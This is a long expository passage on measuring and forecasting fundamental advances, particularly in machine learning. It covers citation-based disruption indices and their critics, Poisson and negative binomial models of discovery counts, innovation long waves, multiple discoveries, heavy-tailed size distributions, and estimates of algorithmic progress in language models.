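Another repair uses embeddings, which represent each paper as a list of numbers. Papers in similar positions in the citation network get similar lists. Huang and Xie describe how a computer learns two lists for each paper, one from the work that came before it and one from the work that followed. The distance between the two lists measures disruption, so a paper scores highly if the research that follows it differs from the research that led to it.

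This avoids a flaw in how D treats simultaneous discoveries. If two teams publish the same discovery and later authors always cite both papers, the two should get the same score. But if the second paper cites the first, every later paper counts as consolidating for the second, and its D is at most zero. The first paper can still score close to 1 if later authors ignore its other references. An embedding depends much less on any single citation, but it is harder to check by hand and still needs years of later papers to score a paper.

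### Objections to measuring breakthroughs this way

Some critics think no formula based on these counts can work. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that D detects changes in what people cite, which can happen for many reasons unrelated to new ideas. They reanalysed data that Cui and colleagues published in *Science* and found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers with a positive D, while China came 66th with 26.9%. The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 1,836 publications, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest-ranked. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in smaller research systems may replace internationally known references with local ones.

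The ranking is good evidence that a positive D means little for an ordinary paper. It is weaker evidence that the highest scores mean little, because these percentages count a paper with a D of 0.001 the same as one with a D of 0.9. The ranking may also be partly due to missing data, since databases are more likely to lack references to local journals.

Newig, Rose and colleagues, in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, describe four kinds of paper that could get a high D without displacing anything:

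- papers that give an old idea a new name, so that later authors cite the new version alone
- famous papers that people cite out of habit or to show which school they belong to
- papers that fail to cite the relevant earlier work
- reviews and other syntheses, which later authors cite instead of the studies they summarise

Newig and colleagues present these as hypotheses and suggest tests for most of them. To test the last of these, we can use results from Zhou and colleagues, who used a language model to classify 1.8 million of their papers as reviews. On average, D was lower for reviews than for original research, so the hypothesis seems wrong for the standard index, at least on average. It holds for ND and 1D, on which reviews scored higher. Renamed ideas would also distort measures based on text, because a program that looks for new words cannot distinguish a new label from a new idea.

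Another objection is that most breakthroughs don't displace earlier work. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss examined 761 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes, and found that scientists had later abandoned only about 1% of them. Wuestman and colleagues, whose work Leibel and colleagues review, classified 335 papers behind *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year and found that 77% addressed a known question in a way that agreed with existing theory, while only 11% challenged earlier work. Even a perfect measure of displacement would miss most breakthroughs like these.

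Krauss's finding applies less well to machine learning. A scientific discovery is usually abandoned only if it turns out to be false, but engineers abandon methods that work as soon as they have better ones. The LSTM, an older network for text, still works, but the transformer replaced it in most language systems. Displacement is therefore a better sign of a fundamental advance in machine learning than in physics, but citations in machine learning are a poor record of it.

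### Citations in machine learning

D can rise or fall when a database splits a paper's citations between its preprint and conference versions. In the earlier worked example, 60 papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite both it and at least one of its references, and 120 cite only its references, so D is 0.2. If half of the citations to the focal paper go to a separate preprint record, the conference version has counts of 30, 10 and 130, and its D falls to 0.12. If the references have duplicate records instead, half of the later citations to them may not match the focal paper's reference list. The counts could then be 70, 10 and 60, raising D to 0.43.

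Researchers also stop citing methods that everyone knows. Few people who train a neural network today cite the 1986 paper on backpropagation. When the methods a new paper builds on become common knowledge, later authors cite only the new paper, which makes it look disruptive even though they still use the older methods. Eventually the new paper's own method becomes common knowledge too, and its citations no longer reflect how widely people use it.

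Some important work has no paper to cite. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it only outlined how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for its own reasoning model in January 2025. Anyone who relies on citations will tend to credit DeepSeek with the advance and date it to 2025.

Published scores for machine learning are biased towards work that appeared in journals. Lin, Li and Wu give a D of 0.42 for latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for sorting documents by topic that appeared in a journal in 2003. Their open dataset of scores covers 49 million journal articles. The transformer, the optimiser Adam and the image-recognition networks AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015) all first appeared as preprints or conference papers, so a dataset of journal articles leaves out the original versions. A journal reprinted the AlexNet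 paper in 2017, but scoring the reprint would date the advance five years late.

Even with complete data, the transformer could not easily get a high score, because its paper cites ResNet, Adam and the LSTM, which are among the most cited works in the field. If these four works each had 100,000 citing papers, with no overlap, the transformer's D would be 100,000/400,000 = 0.25. Every paper that cites the transformer together with one of the other three would lower it further. Yet of those three, the transformer displaced only the LSTM. It was never meant to replace Adam, which its designers used to train it, or ResNet, whose residual connections they built into it.

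### Predicting breakthroughs before they happen

All of these measures need later citations, so they can't identify an advance when it appears. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) look for earlier signs. They represent research as a network of concepts, where each link is weighted by the strength of the connection. Their program uses 59 features of the network and of the concepts' meanings to predict which pairs of concepts will become linked, and then how strong each link will be.

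Maillart and colleagues call these links "structural precursors" of breakthroughs, and the program predicts only the links. Before 2017, a program like this might have predicted more work connecting attention with machine translation, but it could not have predicted the transformer, because no point in the network represented it. Most new links lead to ordinary papers. A high AUC for links is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because two popular concepts are more likely to appear together than two obscure ones, so a program can rank many pairs correctly from popularity alone.

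Discoveries also range from expected to unanticipated, as Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra described in a 2017 essay in *Science*. Physicists had expected to observe gravitational waves for decades, while nobody was looking for antibiotics when Alexander Fleming noticed mould killing bacteria. A method that learns from past patterns should do best on expected discoveries, but a forecaster can often ask the people working on those. Unexpected discoveries are harder to forecast by any method, and they include some of the most important.

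### Finding a few papers among millions

Breakthroughs are so rare that even an excellent measure would mostly flag other papers. Zhou and colleagues had 35 Turing papers among 10.7 million. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other papers would find about 32 of the 35, but it would also flag about 537,000 others. Only about one in 17,000 flagged papers would be a Turing paper.

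Real measures perform worse than this detector. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector has an AUC of 0.98, while the citation count had an AUC of 0.83 on the Turing papers. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to catching only about 37% of them at the same false-alarm rate. For half of the flagged papers to be breakthroughs, a detector that catches 90% would need a false-alarm rate of about three in a million. AUC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates because it averages over the whole ranking, while a forecaster cares only about the very top.

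Citations are useful for narrowing the search for breakthroughs. A forecaster could shortlist the 100 most cited machine-learning papers from each year, or 1,000 for a decade, and have experts read them and choose the breakthroughs. Hindsight would still influence the experts' choices, and the shortlist would miss unpublished work and papers whose citations come late.

The number of papers a detector flags cannot replace that choice, even for measuring the trend. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5.00% to 5.01%, perhaps because authors had started citing slightly differently, the detector would flag another 1,073 papers. That is about 30 times the number of Turing papers in the collection, so we could not detect even a doubling of real breakthroughs from the total.

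## Modelling arrivals as a Poisson process

The standard way to model a dated list of advances is as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a given rate. Historical lists of discoveries fit this model roughly, but they have more years with very many or very few discoveries than it predicts. Machine learning has had so few fundamental advances that a wide range of rates would fit them.

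### The formula and where it comes from

Multiply the arrival rate by the exposure to get m, the expected number of events. The probability of exactly k events is then

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Under the coding rule described earlier, machine learning had about 0.5 fundamental advances per decade. If that rate were exact and constant, m would be 1 for a twenty-year period. The probability would be 37% for no advances, 37% for one, 18% for two, and 8% for three or more. So even at a constant rate of one advance every twenty years on average, there would often be gaps of thirty or forty years.

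The formula follows from a simple model of research. Suppose 20,000 people each try an idea, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a fundamental advance. The probability that they all fail is (1 − 1/20,000)^20,000, or 36.8%, which matches e^(−1) to three figures. The researchers don't need to be equally likely to succeed. As long as each chance is small and the attempts are independent, the number of successes is close to Poisson, and m is the sum of the chances.

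The rate does not have to be constant either. If it changes in a known way, for example because the number of researchers doubles, the forecaster adds up the rate over the period to get m and uses the same formula. This is one reason to measure exposure in researcher-years.

The assumption that advances arrive independently is harder to defend. One advance often makes others possible, as the transformer did for large language models. Researchers also depend on the same hardware and datasets, so a faster chip can help many attempts succeed in the same few years. Both effects bunch advances together. An influential advance can also delay the next one if researchers abandon other approaches to work on it.

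The chance of success per attempt may fall as well, because people find the easy things first. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) uses size as a measure of ease, since large things are easier to find. The average diameter of newly discovered asteroids fell by about 2.5% a year between 1802 and 2008, which halves it every 28 years. The size of newly discovered mammals fell at nearly the same rate. For chemical elements, the paper measures ease by inverse atomic weight, which fell by 0.7% a year. A constant percentage decline fits the asteroid data very well (R² = 0.93) but the mammal and element data poorly (0.31 and 0.35). Nobody has a comparable measure for ideas, which, unlike asteroids, do not come in a fixed stock.

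### A century of great discoveries

The statistical program R includes a dataset, "discoveries", that can be used to test the model on real counts. According to R Documentation's *Yearly Numbers of Important Discoveries*, it gives the number of "great" inventions and scientific discoveries in each year from 1860 to 1959, taken from the 1975 edition of *The World Almanac*. A blog post, *doing bayesian modelling in stata* (2021), lists all 100 values, so anyone can redo the calculations.

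The values add up to 310, a mean of 3.1 a year. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, as the textbook chapter *The Poisson (and Related) Distributions* explains, so the variance should also be about 3.1, but it is 5.1. Counts that have a variance greater than their mean are called overdispersed.

The dispersion test shows whether chance could explain the difference. Add up the squared distances of the yearly counts from their mean, which gives 503, and divide by the mean:

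X² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / x̄ = 503 / 3.1 = 162.

For 100 years of Poisson counts, X² would follow a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. Its mean would be 99, and it would exceed 123 only 5% of the time. A value of 162 or more would occur about once in 15,000 such centuries, so a constant-rate Poisson process does not fit.

The usual alternative is the negative binomial distribution. It lets the rate itself vary at random from year to year, following a gamma distribution with mean m and a shape parameter r. The probability of k events is

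P(k) = Γ(k + r) / (k! Γ(r)) × (r/(r + m))^r × (m/(r + m))^k,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The variance is m + m²/r, so a small r means a rate that varies a lot, and a very large r brings back the Poisson distribution. Matching the mean and variance of the discoveries gives r = 3.1²/(5.08 − 3.1) = 4.85.

| Discoveries in the year | Actual years | Expected, Poisson | Expected, negative binomial |
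|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 12 | 14.0 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 26 | 21.6 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 7 or more | 8 | 3.9 | 8.1 |

The Poisson model predicts only half as many years with no discoveries as there were, and half as many with seven or more. The negative binomial predicts both counts almost exactly but is less accurate for years with one or two discoveries.

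Ignoring overdispersion also makes the estimated rate look too certain. Under the blog post's Poisson model, the estimated mean is 3.11, with a 95% interval of 2.78 to 3.46. Using the actual variance widens the interval by about 28%, to 2.66 to 3.54. This wider interval still assumes that each year is independent of the last.

### Bursts and slow changes in the rate

A good fit does not explain why the counts vary so much. *Negative binomial regression* gives two possible causes of overdispersion. The rate may differ between periods for reasons the model leaves out, or one event may make another more likely, which is called contagion. Both can produce the same negative binomial distribution, so a table of counts like the one above can't distinguish them. The difference matters a lot for forecasting, because under contagion a recent advance is itself a reason to expect another soon.

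Quantifying Health's *How to Plot Time Series in R + Basic Analysis* applies a Ljung–Box test to this series to check whether the count in one year is related to counts in earlier years. The correlation between one year's count and the next is 0.27. If the years were independent, a correlation that far from zero would appear in only about 1 in 200 series. Years with high counts tend to follow other years with high counts, and breaking the series into decades shows where most of this correlation comes from.

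| Decade | Discoveries | Variance divided by mean, within the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1860s | 25 | 1.5 |
| 1870s | 26 | 0.6 |
| 1880s | 52 | 3.1 |
| 1890s | 40 | 0.9 |
| 1900s | 29 | 0.9 |
| 1910s | 44 | 1.3 |
| 1920s | 36 | 0.9 |
| 1930s | 25 | 0.8 |
| 1940s | 21 | 0.7 |
| 1950s | 12 | 1.3 |

A Poisson process gives a ratio of about 1, and nine of the ten decades are close enough to that for chance to explain the difference. The exception is the 1880s, because of 41 discoveries from 1884 to 1888. Apart from that burst, the century looks like a Poisson process whose rate drifted slowly up and down. These slow changes would produce a year-to-year correlation of about 0.22 on their own, which leaves little to be explained by contagion within a year or two.

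The 1950s have the lowest count, with 12 discoveries compared with an average of 31 per decade. If discoveries followed a Poisson process with a constant rate, a count that low would occur in about one decade in 11,000. Science may have slowed down, or the almanac's compilers, looking back from the mid-1970s, may not yet have recognised the decade's achievements.

The individual years favour the second explanation. The series has no discoveries for 1956 or 1957, yet physicists first detected the neutrino in 1956 and explained superconductivity in 1957. Ordinary recognition lag explains only a small part of the shortfall. With the exponential delay used earlier and a mean of ten years, people would have recognised 86% of the decade's discoveries by 1975, and correcting for the rest raises the count only from 12 to 14. The mean delay would have to be about forty years to raise the count to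 the century's average of 31. The compilers may have updated an old list carelessly, or preferred inventions with one famous inventor, which had become less typical by the 1950s.

The decline also began before the 1950s. The war probably explains part of it, since the series has ten discoveries for the seven years from 1940 to 1946. If a list compiled today had many more entries for the 1950s but about the same number for the 1880s, that would suggest the almanac's viewpoint caused the decline. Until someone makes that comparison, the end of this series is not good evidence that discovery slowed.

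### Basic innovations and long waves

Economists have studied the timing of major innovations to explain long economic cycles. In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratieff proposed that capitalist economies rise and fall in waves of roughly fifty years, and Joseph Schumpeter later linked such waves to radical innovations. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that these innovations cluster during depressions, when companies can no longer make money from what they already sell. If the clusters came at regular intervals, a forecaster could use them to predict when the next advances would arrive.

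Silverberg (2003) points out in *Long Waves*, a review of this research, that most researchers who looked for clusters did not use a Poisson process as their baseline. Some used tests designed for bell-shaped data. Some also divided the series into periods they already suspected of being good or bad, which almost guarantees a difference between them.

The lists of innovations also have problems. Mensch took many of his cases from a book about inventions rather than innovations, which was never meant as a representative sample. Alfred Kleinknecht merged several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared on more than one of them, to give it more weight. This can make a true Poisson series look overdispersed. If every event is counted twice, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the ratio of variance to mean rises from 1 to 2.

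Silverberg and Lehnert tested the lists against a Poisson process in 1993. They found that the rate of basic innovations had grown by 0.5% to 1% a year, depending on the list, which means it doubled every 70 to 140 years. Removing this trend greatly reduced the overdispersion but did not eliminate it. If research effort grew at roughly the 3.3% a year that Petersen and colleagues estimate for scientific papers, innovations per unit of effort must have fallen by more than 2% a year. A constant rate per researcher-year would then fit these lists even worse than a constant rate per calendar year.

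Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, merged two earlier lists of innovations, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date given for it. They then split the idea of clustering into several precise hypotheses. The data supported only the weakest, overdispersion, which means that good and bad years are more extreme than chance would make them. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than any Poisson model they tried. They found no evidence of periodicity (clusters at regular intervals) or persistence (one cluster leading to another), so nobody could have predicted from the series when the good and bad years would come.

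de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, analysed the same merged list, which covers 1764 to 1976, and reached the opposite conclusion on periodicity. They modelled the expected number of innovations in year t as

m(t) = exp(α₀ + α₁t + Σ[β₁ᵢ sin(2πt/Cᵢ) + β₂ᵢ cos(2πt/Cᵢ)]),

where each Cᵢ is the length of a cycle in years. To choose the lengths, they tried all 66 values from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, and kept the five at which the fit peaked. Their estimate of α₁ is 0.0105, or growth of about 1% a year, close to the top of Silverberg and Lehnert's range. Leaving the cycles aside, the rate rose from about 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8.

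| Length of cycle | p-value | p-value × 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0082 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | more than 1 |
| 24 years | 0.0046 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | more than 1 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Two of the five cycles are not significant even without correction for multiple testing. The p-values for the other three are too small because they are calculated as if only one length had been tested. Multiplying them by 66 corrects for this and leaves only the 61-year cycle significant. This correction is rather strict, since a 60-year and a 61-year cycle are nearly the same. However, the p-values also assume Poisson variance, and overdispersed data produce apparent patterns more often than that assumption implies.

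The 61-year cycle also repeats only three and a half times in the data, and the model's only trend besides the cycles is steady exponential growth. Silverberg and Verspagen needed a curved trend, so the slow wave could simply reflect that curve. De Groot and Franses also found that the link between innovations and the economy reversed. Before 1850 innovations were scarce at the low points of Kondratieff's waves, and after 1883 they peaked there. Extending the 61-year cycle would put its next low point in 2032, but these problems make it an unsound basis for a forecast.

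Waves in the economy don't require waves of innovation. Silverberg and Lehnert built a model economy in which innovations arrived as a constant-rate Poisson process and spread gradually as companies invested in them. The simulated economy still rose and fell in cycles of 40 to 60 years. A burst of progress in AI could likewise come from developers spreading and scaling up a few advances that arrived at ordinary intervals.

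Silverberg and Verspagen later proposed how real clusters could form without any cycle. Their model places possible technologies on a grid, where each becomes usable only when a chain of working technologies connects it to existing practice. One missing link can block many technologies, so finding it can make several usable at once. Clustering in the model is stronger for more radical innovations, which fits the contrast between smooth patent counts and uneven lists of major innovations. Counts of fundamental advances are therefore likely to be more overdispersed than counts of ordinary papers.

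### When several people make the same discovery

The Poisson model also implies that when many people are trying independently, two or more of them should sometimes make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called them "multiples" and took them as a sign that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a multiple, put forward by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among others.

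Merton had collected 264 multiples (discoveries made independently by two or more people) by 1961, and the historian Derek de Solla Price compared them with a Poisson distribution. Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. An average of one person reaches for each apple, so the distribution's mean, m, is 1.

| People reaching the same discovery | Merton's cases | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries, m = 1 |
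|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 368 |
| 1 | – | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The agreement is close for discoveries made by two to four people and poor above that. Historians look harder for rival claimants to famous discoveries, which may explain some of the excess at the bottom of the table. The more serious weakness is in the first two rows, where Price's 368 in each row comes from the model rather than from data. Nobody can count the discoveries that no one made, and Merton's collection leaves out those that only one person made.

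The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton looked at the fit more closely in 1978 and drew a conclusion quite different from Merton's. If m is about 1, chance alone explains the multiples, and more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, which is hard to reconcile with calling discoveries inevitable.

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner favoured a third explanation, based on communication, in two 1983 papers listed in IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science. On this view, two people make the same discovery when news of the first has not reached the second in time to stop their work. Each discovery then makes a repeat less likely, so discoveries with five or six independent claimants should be rarer than a Poisson process predicts. In Merton's collection they are more common than it predicts. But that collection covers centuries of both slow and fast communication, and mixing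 different rates produces an excess of large multiples by itself. Simonton (1986) responded with an analysis of their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*. The data can't settle a dispute between models this similar, because there are only five counts and none for discoveries with zero or one claimants.

More recent studies avoid the problem by starting from all the work in a field instead of a collection of famous cases. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several:

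- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.
- In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017 had more than one team working on them independently.
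- In evolutionary medicine, more than one paper introduced the same new technical term in the same year for 5.6% of terms, which Clancy considers an overestimate.
- The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, which is about 0.02% of the patents applied for over a similar period.

If 2.5% of discoveries have more than one independent discoverer, m is about 0.05, a twentieth of Price's figure. Clancy applies such rates to an idea that its discoverer drops. If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54% to 67%.

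A very low rate of multiples does not imply that a few geniuses drive progress, contrary to an argument quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). When there are far more possible projects than researchers, people will rarely duplicate each other's work even if any competent person could do it. Researchers also avoid problems they know someone else has solved, so the number of multiples understates how many people would eventually have succeeded.

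Wars and political barriers come closer to a real experiment. Clancy describes how the paper titles of scientists on opposite sides of the First World War grew less similar in every year of the fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans hardly touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on similar problems. Good ideas can evidently stay undiscovered for decades even when capable people are looking for them.

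Clancy concludes, however, that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, because such ideas attract more attempts. Backpropagation fits this, since several people reinvented it in the fifteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis. Without the thesis, the method would probably have arrived only a few years later. An advance whose importance nobody expects is more likely to depend on one person or team. If others would find an advance at a rate of h per year, losing its discoverer delays it by 1/h years on average, which is two years when h is 0.5 and forty years when h is 0.025.

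The value of m also determines how much extra research effort helps. The share of possible discoveries that somebody makes is 1 − e^(−m). At m = 0.05, doubling the number of researchers raises this share from 4.9% to 9.5%, so discoveries nearly double. At m = 1, it raises the share from 63% to 86%, an increase of only 37%, because most newcomers duplicate what others would have found anyway. If many laboratories pursue the same few big ideas, a forecast that assumes advances are proportional to researcher-years will be too high.

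### Four advances in seventeen years

For machine learning, the choice between these models matters much less than the shortage of events. Scott Alexander's list has four advances in the 17 years since January 2010, or 0.24 a year.

The standard 95% interval for a Poisson count includes every value of m that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For four events, the lower limit is m = 1.09, at which four or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is m = 10.24, at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Divided by 17 years, these limits give 0.06 to 0.60 advances a year, or from one every 16 years to one every 20 months.

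R's poisson.test function calculates this interval, and Publishable Stuff (2014) offers a Bayesian version whose prior is close to a gamma distribution with shape 0.5. For four events in 17 years, the Bayesian version gives 0.08 to 0.56 a year. For the coding rule's two advances in 42 years, poisson.test gives 0.006 to 0.17 a year, so the upper limit is about 30 times the lower. None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about which methods belong on the list.

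Overdispersion would widen these intervals only slightly. The rate of great discoveries in the almanac varied by about a third from decade to decade, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. If the rate in machine learning varies as much, the standard deviation of a count of four rises from 2.0 to 2.4. No one could detect such variation from the list itself. Its four advances fall in four separate years, so the variance of the yearly counts is slightly below their mean and the dispersion test would show nothing unusual.

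Four events are also too few to detect a trend. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the arrival rate doubled halfway through the 17 years. If the rate never changed, each advance was equally likely to fall in either half, and all four would land in the second half by chance 1 time in 16. Even that result, the strongest evidence of acceleration that four events can provide, would fall short of the usual 5% standard. Two of Alexander's four advances came in each half, and the 95% interval for the change in rate runs from a 93% fall to a fourteenfold increase.

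The forecaster would need about 70 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. At Alexander's rate, that would take 300 years. With a lower threshold, the forecaster would have 70 events much sooner, but most would be far smaller advances than the transformer, and the rate of small advances helps to predict large ones only if the forecaster knows how the sizes of advances are distributed.

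## Measuring the size of advances, and heavy-tailed models

Small advances are far more common than large ones, so a count of advances needs a minimum size for what it includes. Without one, a forecaster can get almost any arrival rate by including or leaving out small ones. A single large advance can also matter more than many small ones. Silverberg points out that Joseph Schumpeter, who linked long economic waves to radical innovations, thought one innovation could start a wave if it was radical enough, and never said that such innovations had to come in clusters.

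### Power laws

Forecasters often use a power law to connect the arrival rate to the minimum size. If advances of at least size x₀ arrive at a rate r, the rate of advances larger than x is

R(x) = r (x/x₀)^(−a).

The exponent a controls how quickly large advances become rare. Doubling the threshold halves the rate if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2. When a is small, the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total.

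Suppose a field produces two advances of size 1 or more a year, or 100 in fifty years. The kth largest will typically have a size of about (100/k)^(1/a), because the formula predicts k advances at least that large.

| | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances larger than 1 | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| Larger than 2 | 1 a year | 1 every 2 years |
| Larger than 10 | 1 every 5 years | 1 every 50 years |
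| Larger than 100 | 1 every 50 years | 1 every 5,000 years |
| Typical size of the largest in 50 years | 100 | 10 |
| Its share of all progress | 19% | 5% |

The lists of machine-learning advances compared earlier give rates that differ by up to a factor of seven. A sevenfold difference in threshold would explain this if a is 1, and a 2.6-fold difference would be enough if a is 2.

Chance matters much more when a is 1. In one out of ten fifty-year periods, the largest advance would be bigger than about 950 and account for roughly 70% of all progress. With a = 2, the figures are 31 and 15%. When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average size of past advances tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. That makes it a poor guide to the size of the next one.

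### The value of patents

Economists have better data on the size of advances than historians of science do, because patents and licences earn money. In 2000 Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight data sets on inventions from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% of inventions earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. In related work that year, they and Jörg Kukies simulated how such unequal returns could arise. Their most detailed simulations suggested that the opportunities open to innovators are very unequal to begin with.

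In 2007, Silverberg and Verspagen estimated that the exponent a was between about 0.6 and 1 for financial returns and between 3 and 5 for patent citations. With a = 1, one patent in a hundred is at least 100 times the minimum size, but with a = 4, one in a hundred is at least 3.2 times the minimum. Citation counts may therefore greatly understate how much more valuable the best inventions are than ordinary ones.

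They also found that the distributions looked lognormal overall, but with heavier tails. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, which happens when size is the product of many independent factors. A lognormal can look almost the same as a power law in a small sample but give a very different forecast. The two distributions in this table match in how large the top tenth and top hundredth of advances are.

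| Share of advances that are larger | Size, power law with a = 1 | Size, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 540 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 |

With 100 advances on record, a forecaster could hardly tell which distribution was right, yet an advance larger than 10,000 is about twenty times as likely under the power law as under the alternative.

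Even a forecaster who is sure of the power law needs many advances to estimate a precisely. The standard estimate from n advances is a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀). If five advances give an estimate of 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 2.05, which covers both columns of the first table. If 100 advances give the same estimate, the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.21.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

In machine learning, the most common measure of an advance's size is its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute to match an old one, its gain is 10. Gains multiply, so a forecaster has to take their logarithms before adding them. Base 2 is convenient because the logarithm is then the number of doublings, which is three for a gain of 8.

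Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−p(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−q(Y−Y₀)).

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The exponential terms represent better algorithms, which let a model of the same size, trained on the same data, reach a lower loss each year. In the preferred version, which was simpler than the best-fitting one and fitted almost as well, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

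Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half as large. The equation assumes that progress is smooth, so the fit is not evidence that progress was smooth. When they allowed the rate to change once, in a year they chose, they found slightly faster progress after every date they tried, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced.

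Whitfill (2025) raises a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on the quality of their algorithms, which the dataset does not record. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might use less data because it can lead the market anyway. The fit would then attribute too little improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also have the most data, the error is reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, where algorithms really improved by 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

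Whitfill's evidence for an overestimate is the exponent β. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a value of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since the rate of progress in using data is q/β, a first correction would make it nine times slower. Because this correction applies to the yearly rate and not to the total, slowing all progress ninefold would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. That is less than most estimates for the transformer alone, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill presents it as only a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low β to the scale of the models in their data.

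Other observational data do not show whether gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models by benchmark scores and finds that capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, but it had too few suitable models to test for an effect of scale.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, removing one component at a time from a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

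| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's input instead of its output | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

The complete modern transformer had a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain implied by multiplying the separate estimates, because the components' effects partly depend on one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a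 factor of 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 value on the trend line for notable models, and got a total gain of 3,360. The largest models of the time used far more, around 10²⁵.

| Source | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
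| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data (the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 | 12% |

This leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate, but the comparison is not quite fair. Ho and colleagues gave 22,000 for the years from 2014, but Gundlach and colleagues apply it to the years from 2012. If compute needs halved every eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold. Even if small improvements filled the whole gap, the transformer would still account for 59% of a total of 22,000 or 51% of a total of 93,000.

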